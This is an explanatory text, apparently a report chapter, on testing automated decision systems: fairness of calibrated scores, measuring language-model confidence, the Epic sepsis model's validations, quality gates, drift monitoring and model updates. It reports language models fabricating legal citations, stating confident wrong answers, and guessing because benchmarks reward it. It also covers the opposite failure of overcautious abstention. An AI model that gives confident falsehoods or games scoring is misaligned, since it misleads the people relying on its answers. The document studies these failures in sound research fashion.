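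Some defenders of calibrated scores deny that unequal false-positive rates show unfairness. They argue that to equalise the rates, the agency would have to use a higher threshold for group A, and so would investigate someone in group B but not someone in group A with the same risk. This objection is serious where the flag leads to help, such as an extra medical scan, because people with equal need ought to get equal help. It is weaker where the flag leads to a penalty or an intrusive investigation, since innocent people in group A then bear a heavier burden because of what others in their group have done. The theorems show that an agency has to choose, but not which option it should choose.

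The argument also depends on the base rates being accurate. An agency that investigated group A more often in the past will have found more overpayments there, so its records will exaggerate the difference between the groups. Scores calibrated against those records will reproduce the exaggeration, and a reliability diagram drawn from the same records will not reveal it.

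## Can language models tell when they are likely to be wrong?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text and answer in ordinary sentences. A hospital or public body can use one to summarise records, sort letters or answer questions. Language models also produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Magzter's *SCIENTISTS FIND A NEW WAY TO SPOT AI HALLUCINATIONS* reports that a court fined two lawyers $5,000 in June 2023 after one of them used ChatGPT for a filing and it added citations to cases that never existed.

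A confidence score on each citation might have warned the lawyers, but such scores are harder to define for free text. An image classifier scores each option on a fixed list. Suppose a benefits office asks a language model to read a claimant's file and say when her last job ended. "30 June", "June 30" and "the last day of June" are the same answer, but the model gives each wording its own probability. Even marking the answer right or wrong requires a rule about wording. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared two ways of measuring confidence and found that, in some settings, changing the marking rule could change which one looked better.

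A long answer can also be partly right. If a summary of a medical record makes 20 statements, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the summary has only a 36 per cent chance of being free of errors. A single confidence score for the summary would not show the doctor which statements to check. A score for each statement would be more useful, but a person or another program has to divide the text into statements first.

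### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it uses the softmax function to give every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its probability is 0.36. Long answers get low probabilities whether or not they are right, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71.

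Language models compute token probabilities as they generate an answer, so using them requires no extra queries, but the vendor has to release them. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models and could get these probabilities for only two.

A token probability measures how likely a piece of text is, so a true answer in unusual words can have a low probability. The probability also depends on all the text before the answer. Kim and Kang took answers to four sets of questions from five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). They computed each answer's token score twice, once after the bare question and once after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability. Although the answers and their marks stayed the same, the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.73, and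 the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The scores were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the original prompt.

Most of the shift came from the instruction in the prompt, and the shift also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters. An agency that uses token probabilities should therefore measure them with the same prompt that produced the answer, and retest them whenever it rewrites the prompt.

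### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model, as Kim and Kang do when they prompt it for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". This takes one query and works with any model, including those whose vendors don't release token probabilities.

However, the model generates the stated number as it does any other text, and nothing in the procedure ties that number to how often the model is right. In Kim and Kang's tests, stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 43 percentage points on average (ECE 0.433). Kim and Kang also inserted other answers into the model's reply and let it write only the probability. The resulting probabilities barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and they favoured the model's own wrong answers.

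*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was linked to whether a model gave an answer or declined to, even after statistical adjustment for the token-based score, used as a rough proxy for correctness. A model that has settled on an answer tends to report high confidence in it, whether or not the answer is right.

Careless measurement has made stated confidence look worse than it is. If a model answers "no" with 95 per cent confidence, the implied probability of "yes" is 5 per cent, and a tester who needs that probability has to convert the number. Sun and colleagues attribute part of stated confidence's poor reputation to researchers who compare confidence in the answer with the probability of "yes" without converting one to the other.

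### Agreement across repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement alone would have been a reason not to rely on any of them.

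Simple counting of identical answers fails when the wording varies. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before it measures how spread out they are. A second model usually does the grouping, and puts two answers together if each implies the other. The entropy is then

H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers with a given meaning and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the benefits office asks ten times when the claimant's job ended.

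| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| 31 July | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 31 May | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The entropy of the ten answers, grouped by meaning, is 0.90. It would be 0 if they all meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all meant different things. If the six June answers used four wordings (one shared by three answers and three used once each) and the three July answers used two, the entropy computed on exact wordings would be 1.83. About half of that apparent uncertainty would come from differences in phrasing.

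Before using an entropy of 0.90, the office has to check on files with known dates how often answers with that much disagreement are right, because entropy is not a probability. Farquhar and colleagues brought the method to wide attention in *Nature* in June 2024. Magzter reported at the time that it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones about 79 per cent of the time, some ten points better than other leading methods.

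Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them takes more. The method also misses mistakes that the model repeats. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time, although there is only one. If nine of ten such answers were 2, the entropy would be only 0.33, and the answer would look fairly safe. Answers can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. If the claimant had two jobs, the model may give different dates only because the office didn't specify which job it meant.

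### Checkers and probes

A separate checker is a second model, or the same model in a new query, that reads the question and the answer and assesses whether the answer is right. It requires at least one more query. A checker that also receives the claimant's file can test whether the date in the answer appears there. Without the file, it can only draw on its training, and if it was trained on much the same text as the first model, it may make the same mistakes.

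A trained probe instead uses the thousands of intermediate values that a model's network computes while producing an answer. The developer records these values for many answers that people have marked right or wrong, then trains a small classifier to predict the mark. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that the values carry information about accuracy. Running a trained probe takes very little computation, but developing one requires marked answers, and buyers of commercial systems rarely have access to the model's internal values. A probe trained on general-knowledge questions may also fail on welfare files.

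Any component that learns from marked examples can introduce new mistakes. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini ten narrower questions about each case and trained a formula to combine the replies. In each of two cases that asked whether one sentence follows from another, the model's stated confidence had implied an 85 per cent chance that it does not. The formula cut this to 9 per cent in one case, which corrected an error, and to 13 per cent in the other, which replaced a right answer with a confident wrong one. The replies were nearly the same in both cases, so the formula gave similar estimates.

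### Calibrated, well ranked or usable?

An agency needs scores with good calibration, good discrimination and enough distinct values to give it a choice of thresholds. Researchers often test only one of these properties, and a score can have one and lack another. In Kim and Kang's tests, token scores after the bare question were better calibrated than stated confidence (an ECE of 0.309 against 0.433) but ranked answers much worse (an AUC of 0.57 against 0.70). After the original prompt, token scores were better than stated confidence on both measures, with an ECE of 0.308 and an AUC of 0.76.

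Recalibration cannot create new thresholds. Sun and colleagues measured how many distinct confidence levels each model used, in 25 combinations of model and question set. When models stated their confidence, the median was six levels, and typically 58 per cent of cases shared a single level. An office that wants to automate the 70 per cent of its cases with the highest confidence might therefore have to choose between, say, 58 and 85 per cent.

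The results below are for PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research. The last column shows the number of levels after Sun and colleagues combined the ten narrower questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Levels, stated confidence | Levels, ten questions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.6% | 6 | 105 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 90.3% | 13 | 241 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.1% | 9 | 240 |
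| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.4% | 10 | 161 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84.6% | 6 | 247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 11 | 238 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 82.0% | 7 | 249 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.0% | 4 | 148 |
| GPT-5-nano | 62.2% | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5-nano gave almost every answer the same confidence, so an operator could only accept all of its answers or none. For the other models, the combined questions gave far more confidence levels. But with only about 267 test questions, moving the threshold by one level often changes whether a single answer is accepted, which is too little evidence to show that the new threshold is safer.

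More levels did not mean better ranking. Sun and colleagues plotted the error rate among accepted answers across the full range of thresholds. Stated confidence did better in 12 of the 25 combinations, and the combined questions did better in 10. They also tried ten paraphrases of the original question. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, paraphrases raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.80 to 0.95 on the sentence task but lowered it from 0.94 to 0.79 on PubMedQA. Extra queries tended to help the weaker models and sometimes harmed the stronger ones.

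By the same measure, Sun and colleagues found that stated confidence ranks cases surprisingly well. This finding calls for some caution because the measure tests how well scores separate questions whose true answer is yes from those where it is no. A model that is right nine times in ten and always states 95 per cent confidence would do well on it, but its scores would not help anyone find the wrong answers.

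Asking for more precise confidence scores added noise and made the scores worse at ranking answers. When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimal places, ranking fell in all six combinations they tried. For GPT-4o-mini on PubMedQA, the ranking score dropped from 0.94 to 0.58.

Token probabilities were a cheaper way to get finer thresholds, but 65–94 per cent of the raw probabilities were above 0.99. Temperature scaling spread them out. With thresholds 0.005 apart, this raised the share of cases that GPT-4o-mini could settle at a 5 per cent error rate from 0–5 per cent to 63–75 per cent. Scaling did not change the order of the cases, so it would not have helped a system that stored exact scores and could set its threshold anywhere.

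Review thresholds do not carry over from one set-up to another. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) found that the same threshold flagged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent of GPT-4o's outputs, depending on the prompt and output format.

### Do reasoning models do better?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which often makes them more accurate. DeepSeek-R1, for example, spells out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and correctly counts one D. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates less than earlier models. But a model can make fewer mistakes without getting better at flagging those that remain.

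Evidence is mixed on whether language models can flag their likely errors. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) compared models' judgements with the confidence experts had assigned to statements about climate science. Reasoning models performed best, but they became more overconfident when they were allowed to reason for longer. The study also tested models against expert ratings of whether substances cause cancer.

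In one analysis, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked only at questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Moving from low to high reasoning raised ECE on these questions by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Because accuracy on these questions is zero, ECE equals average confidence, so the result shows that longer reasoning made the models more confident in wrong answers. It doesn't show that their calibration worsened overall. On short factual questions, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between reasoning models and ordinary ones, perhaps because such questions need little reasoning.

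Token probabilities are also harder to interpret in reasoning models. The model's reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the final token can have a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was weak. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* therefore treats token scores from reasoning models as a secondary measure. On the easier benchmarks, Gemini Flash 3's token scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence did, but reasoning models did not show this advantage consistently.

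Most of these tests used small or older models, so an agency that buys a newer one should run new tests of that model's confidence. So far there is little reason to assume that longer reasoning makes a model better at signalling its mistakes.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that ordinary training and grading reward guessing. Their argument begins with pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. To write only true statements, a model would need some way to tell true ones from plausible false ones. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors picked at random, and the model's own probabilities decide which to accept. They prove that

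E ≥ 2M − V/W − δ.

E is the share of the model's responses that are wrong, and M is the share of test statements that its probabilities misclassify. V is the number of valid responses to a question, and W is the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the probabilities misclassify a quarter of statements about birthdays and δ is close to zero, at least 49 per cent of the model's answers to birthday questions will be wrong.

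Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. They base this on a statistical method from Alan Turing, which uses the share of facts seen only once to estimate how many have not been seen at all.

These errors are avoidable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise responded "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Developers also train models further after pretraining, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the benchmarks developers use to compare them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

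Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions, and a guess at any of the other 30 has a 20 per cent chance of being right. If one model answers "I don't know" to those 30 and the other guesses, the first scores 70 and the second scores 76 on average. The second ranks higher on the leaderboard, even though it gives an average of 24 false answers. Search tools do not remove this incentive, since guessing still raises the model's expected score whenever a search finds nothing.

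Their remedy is to put a confidence target t in the instructions of existing benchmarks. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a target of 75 per cent the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). The cautious model still scores 70, while the one that guesses falls to 76 − 72 = 4.

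A tester can then ask the same questions with different targets and check whether the model answers fewer of them, but more accurately, as the target rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. This method avoids the problem of wording, because the model never has to give a probability for a particular phrase. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later published a peer-reviewed version of the argument in *Nature*, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

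### Objections to the remedy

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better benchmarks cannot solve the problem. On this view, a language model has no mechanism for detecting when its text lacks a basis in fact, so "I don't know" is just another pattern it learns to reproduce. The strong form of this claim is hard to reconcile with Kim and Kang's results, because scores unrelated to the truth would have an AUC of 0.5, not 0.76. But the objection has some merit, since a model that abstains based on such imperfect scores will withhold some right answers and still give some wrong ones.

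It is also uncertain how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues blame both a lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing, but do not separate the two causes by experiment. It proposes doing so by comparing how a model responds to questions about obscure but real matters and to questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve the fact in both cases, but an honest response to one differs from an honest response to the other.

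Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* predicts that users would leave if a model answered "I don't know" to even 30 per cent of their questions. Velldal, a researcher interviewed in Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, would rather a model admitted that it didn't know, though he agrees that an overcautious one is not much use. The objection is weaker in a benefits office or a hospital than in a consumer product, because "I don't know" can send the file to someone who can find out, while a fluent wrong answer may persuade the reader to stop looking. But staff then have to deal with every case the model declines.

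Penalising errors in training can also leave a model stuck answering "I don't know". In one common method, the developer generates several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response is "I don't know", they all score the same, and nothing pushes the model to attempt an answer again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse, proposes a repair, and notes that another team had already reported an "abstention trap".

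An agency that buys a finished model does not control its training, but it can put the penalties in the prompt. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach without changing the models themselves. The agency can test whether the instruction works by running past cases with known answers at several confidence targets. If the model answers just as many questions at a target of 90 per cent as at 50 per cent, and gets just as many wrong, the instruction has had no useful effect.

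## How is a system's quality tested before and during use?

Testing a system's quality means evaluating the data behind it, each input it receives, the model, and the whole system in daily use. A good result for one does not guarantee a good result for the others. A model can be accurate on sharp photographs but useless in a clinic that cannot take them. It can also work well for a year and then change when the vendor installs a new version.

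### The data

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for hospital records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates each patient's risk from those records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that the company's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021)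 reports an AUC of 0.63 when the model was tested on 27,697 patients in Michigan.

Part of the gap came from the labels, the recorded answers that developers use to train and test a model. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan team considered billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, but did not think that Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Billing codes are also a poor guide to when a patient became ill, and an early warning depends on that timing.

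Version 1 of the model may also have performed poorly because it used antibiotics as a predictor, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order as evidence can look accurate in old records without giving the doctor new information. 2 Minute Medicine's *artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* summarises a study that measured the effect of timing. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, with scores from before the first signs of treatment. An evaluator should therefore check that every input exists when the system has to give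 its output.

Careful definitions of the right answer can also disagree. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits in and around Boston. Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research, gave 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89 for version 2 of the model. The definition used for public-health surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85, and the one used for hospital quality reporting gave 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94. The model's scores for the visits were identical each time, so a buyer who reads "AUC 0.94" needs to know which definition the tester used.

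When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records, they count only patients for whom someone ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed is labeled as not having sepsis. A model that misses the same patient is then scored as correct.

Small groups need a separate check because even a huge dataset can contain almost no relevant cases. Dutta and colleagues had 1,397 obstetric admissions but only one case of sepsis under Sepsis-3 (AUC 0.80) and one under the surveillance definition (AUC 0.04). The confidence intervals were narrow (0.78 to 0.81 for Sepsis-3) only because resampling a single case cannot show how much other cases would differ from it. A hospital therefore cannot use either AUC to judge how well the system works for obstetric patients.

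Good data make it reasonable to build and test a model for a particular purpose, but they do not show that the model works.

### The single input

A quality gate checks each input and rejects inadequate ones before anyone uses the model's output. For example, with version 2 of its sepsis model, Epic recommends disregarding scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because such scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30.1 per cent of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. A threshold that catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases therefore catches only about 42 per cent of the total.

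Gates also disadvantage the people whose inputs fail. Google had developed a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) examines its use at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses there normally sent the photographs to a specialist and waited weeks for an answer, so immediate results could be a real improvement.

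In the first six months the system rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Pupils open wider in the dark, which makes a good photograph easier to take, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. The quality check was also strict, rejecting images with a little blur or a dark patch that nurses thought they could read themselves. Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for fear of causing them needless hardship.

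The gate did protect patients from guesses based on bad images. In an invented example, it rejects 210 of 1,000 images, and the model would have been right on 85 per cent of those. The gate then prevents about 32 wrong results and sends away about 178 people whose results would have been right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a wrong result would do and how far away the specialist is. A developer can calculate these numbers only if someone grades the rejected images too, so a test that drops them from the dataset can't show how many correct results the gate blocks.

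Blur is easy to define in advance, but many sharp images are also unsuitable, for example because they come from a new type of camera or show a disease that was absent from the training data. Out-of-distribution detection tries to catch such unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far each input lies from the training cases. The model's own confidence is a weak guide because it can be high even for unfamiliar inputs.

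Range checks on individual values catch impossible entries, such as an age of 430, but miss odd combinations. Haemoglobin and haematocrit are two blood measurements that normally rise and fall together. Let z₁ and z₂ be a patient's two results, each expressed as a number of standard deviations from the average, and let r be the correlation between them. A distance that allows for the correlation is d, where

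d² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²).

With a correlation of 0.9, a patient who is two standard deviations above average on both test results has a distance of about 2.1, which is unremarkable. A patient who is two above on one result and two below on the other has a distance of about 8.9. Each result would pass a range check, but the pair is so unusual that a laboratory error is a likely explanation. For photographs, developers can apply the same idea to the network's intermediate values.

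The developer then needs a cut-off, and can set it using familiar cases that were not used in training. If the detector flags the most distant 5 per cent of those cases, it will also raise false alarms on about 5 per cent of ordinary inputs. If one input in 200 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 90 per cent of those, then among 10,000 inputs it will flag 45 unfamiliar ones and about 498 ordinary ones, so about 92 per cent of its alarms will be false.

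An unfamiliar input does not always lead to a wrong output either, since a model may work well on images from a new camera. It is worse when the distance is small but the output is wrong, which can happen if a rare disease closely resembles a healthy eye in the features the network uses. A small distance therefore shows only that the input resembles the training cases in those features. The 90 per cent in the example also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester thought of trying.

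### The model in new places

External validation means testing a model on cases from places or periods that the developer did not use. In the 2021 Michigan test, the Epic Sepsis Model raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospitalisations but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Only about 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Tests at more hospitals also found weaknesses in the Epic sepsis model. In a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across validations of version 1. The lowest figure matches the result for scores from before treatment, so some of the spread probably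 comes from how researchers tested the model rather than from the hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled the evidence on several of Epic's models and found lower and more variable AUCs than the company had reported. TechTarget reports that the average for the sepsis model was 0.65.

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still ran version 1. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It outperformed version 1 at every site.

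| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The most practical finding is that the right threshold differs between hospitals, so each hospital has to find its own from its own outcomes. A score of 14 at Michigan corresponded to a score of 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's threshold. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 from their hospitals' version of the model does not mean a 60 per cent risk.

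The AUCs in the table also somewhat overstate the model's performance, because they measure it over a whole hospital stay. The system produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who sees one wants to know about the next few hours. When Wong and colleagues tested individual scores against sepsis within four hours, the AUCs fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. At Michigan, it took 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis.

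Easy cases can raise the overall figure as well. In 68 per cent of the visits in Dutta and colleagues' data, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that wants to use the model on its wards should give more weight to the figure for admitted patients.

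Testing a model during live use can also inflate its apparent accuracy, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help determine whether the patient counts as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they found that sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. Dutta and colleagues avoided it with a silent trial, in which the hospitals' computers stored the scores for months without showing them to staff. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82 per cent of Sepsis-3 cases, and doctors would have had to assess almost nine patients for each true case. A hospital can run such a trial before it starts using the alerts.

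A successful external validation is evidence that one version of a model performs well, with a given threshold and definition of the right answer, in places like those tested. It does not show that patients benefit. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether alerts saved lives.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

Accuracy can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Yorke tested this with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on a task like those public bodies now give to such models. The model labelled a sample of 1,200 questions that British MPs put to the Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008. Human coders had already assigned each question to one of 21 policy topics, and Yorke counted a label as correct if it matched theirs.

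The standard set-up gave the model full descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six worked examples. The other seven set-ups each changed one element, for instance by leaving out the examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning or naming the historical period. An agency could reasonably have chosen any of the eight, and their accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

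Of the 1,199 questions with a full set of answers, 291 (24.3 per cent) received different labels from different set-ups. In one, an MP asked about a women's refuge in financial crisis. Five set-ups labelled the question law and crime, as the human coders had, and three chose social welfare. Both labels are defensible, but a count of Parliament's priorities will include only one.

Some of this variation was noise. Yorke ran the standard set-up five times, and 65 questions (5.4 per cent) changed label at least once, even though the model was on its least random setting. On average, two identical runs disagreed on 2.8 per cent of labels, while the alternative set-ups disagreed with the standard one on 5.0 to 11.6 per cent. However, the repeat runs came about five months after the main experiment, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between, so the set-ups may not account for all of the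 difference.

Reporting results only for questions on which all the set-ups agree, as if agreement were a sign of quality, can make a system look more accurate than it will be in use. This filter leaves 908 of the 1,199 questions and raises the standard set-up's accuracy from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent without changing any labels. An agency that has to classify all 1,199 will not get 79 per cent. The filter also removed half of the questions about public lands, so the higher figure describes a different mix of topics.

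Disagreement between set-ups is still useful for finding hard cases. Based on Yorke's totals, the standard set-up was right on only about 40 per cent of the disputed questions, so sending those to a person would make sense. But on another 191 questions, all eight set-ups agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label. The set-ups may have shared a mistake, since they all use the same model, or the coders may have been wrong. Counting how many set-ups agree cannot settle which explanation is correct.

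Yorke also tried a rule that sends an output to a human reviewer if its token-based score is below 0.99. With the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36.0 per cent of outputs, and the labels it did not flag were 83.6 per cent accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, it flagged 0.9 per cent, and the rest were 68.7 per cent accurate, barely above the 68.5 per cent for all outputs. By these figures, about 126 labels that differed from the human coding would have gone unreviewed in the first case and about 372 in the second, a difference that a manager who knew only that "uncertain outputs go to a person" would not have noticed.

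This comparison is seriously limited because the program read its score at one selected token, which could come before the final answer when the model reasoned first. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. It also doesn't show how many mistakes reviewers would have corrected, since none took part. It does show that an agency should test the rule that selects cases for review as well as the labels.

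Conclusions drawn from many outputs can be more stable than the individual outputs. In Yorke's experiment, the same five topics were the largest in every set-up. But government operations, which ranked first in most set-ups, fell below international affairs in three. An agency could rely on the labels to identify the main topics, but one set-up would not be enough to establish which topic is largest. The experiment covers one model and one task, so the size of these effects for other models and tasks is unknown.

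### The system in operation

Testing before launch cannot cover everything that happens in use. In one of the Thai clinics, the internet connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about half as many patients as planned. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) describe how companies and public agencies in Sweden run such systems in *AI Application Operations*. They recommend monitoring the data, the model, the service that delivers the model's outputs and the application together. They also recommend that organisations decide, before building anything, which results would justify the next stage, and treat those thresholds as provisional until the system is in real use. They cite a review which found that most monitoring still covers a narrow set of technical measures.

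Drift is distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. The direct way to detect it is to keep comparing outputs with outcomes. Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis model's AUC for each week of their trial and found no decline. A hospital can check this often because it learns within days who developed sepsis, but a breast-screening programme needs up to two years to learn which cancers it missed.

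While outcomes are pending, an organisation can at least watch whether inputs and scores change. Lenders often use the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose a lender used to score 50 per cent of applicants as low risk, 30 per cent as medium and 20 per cent as high, and this month the shares are 40, 30 and 30. The population stability index is 0.022 + 0 + 0.041, or about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 need no action, although the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half.

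The index can also mislead in either direction. If a lender advertises to a new group of customers and the model works equally well for them, the index rises even though nothing is wrong. If a large employer closes and its workers start to miss payments, their records, and therefore their scores, may look the same as before. The index then stays near zero while the model becomes badly wrong. A high index is a reason to investigate, but a low one is only weak evidence that the model still works.

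If the confidence scores are calibrated, their average estimates the system's current accuracy. A fall in the average from 0.90 to 0.84 suggests that the share of wrong outputs has risen from about 10 to 16 per cent. This method works when the system receives more hard cases of a familiar kind, but it fails when the meaning of the inputs has changed, because the scores are then no longer calibrated.

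A random audit is better when a person can establish the right answer without waiting. If a benefits system is normally wrong in 5 per cent of cases, an officer who rechecks 200 random files should find about ten errors, and usually between 4 and 16. Twenty errors would be a clear warning. But if only 20 of the files concern casual workers, the officer expects one error among them, and finding two would not show that the system had become less accurate for that group, even though the error rate in the sample had doubled. The agency therefore has to draw extra files from groups it has reason to worry about.

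The audit must include cases the system cleared as well as those it flagged. Otherwise the organisation will see only some of the system's errors, however long it waits. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an agency that investigates only flagged claimants will not discover the overpayments it missed.

### What an update changes

Vendors replace models, sometimes several times in a few years. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial program for breast screening, on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway. Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk. Radiologists had read the images between 2009 and 2018, so the outcomes were known.

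| Examinations with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| Radiologists' false alarms | 774 of 3,071 (25.2%) | 963 of 3,071 (31.4%) |

The newer version looks better on cancers found at screening, but radiologists had found those cancers without it. It did no better than the older version on cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include the ones radiologists missed. It also gave its top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled and found to be healthy. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the net benefit in practice is unknown.

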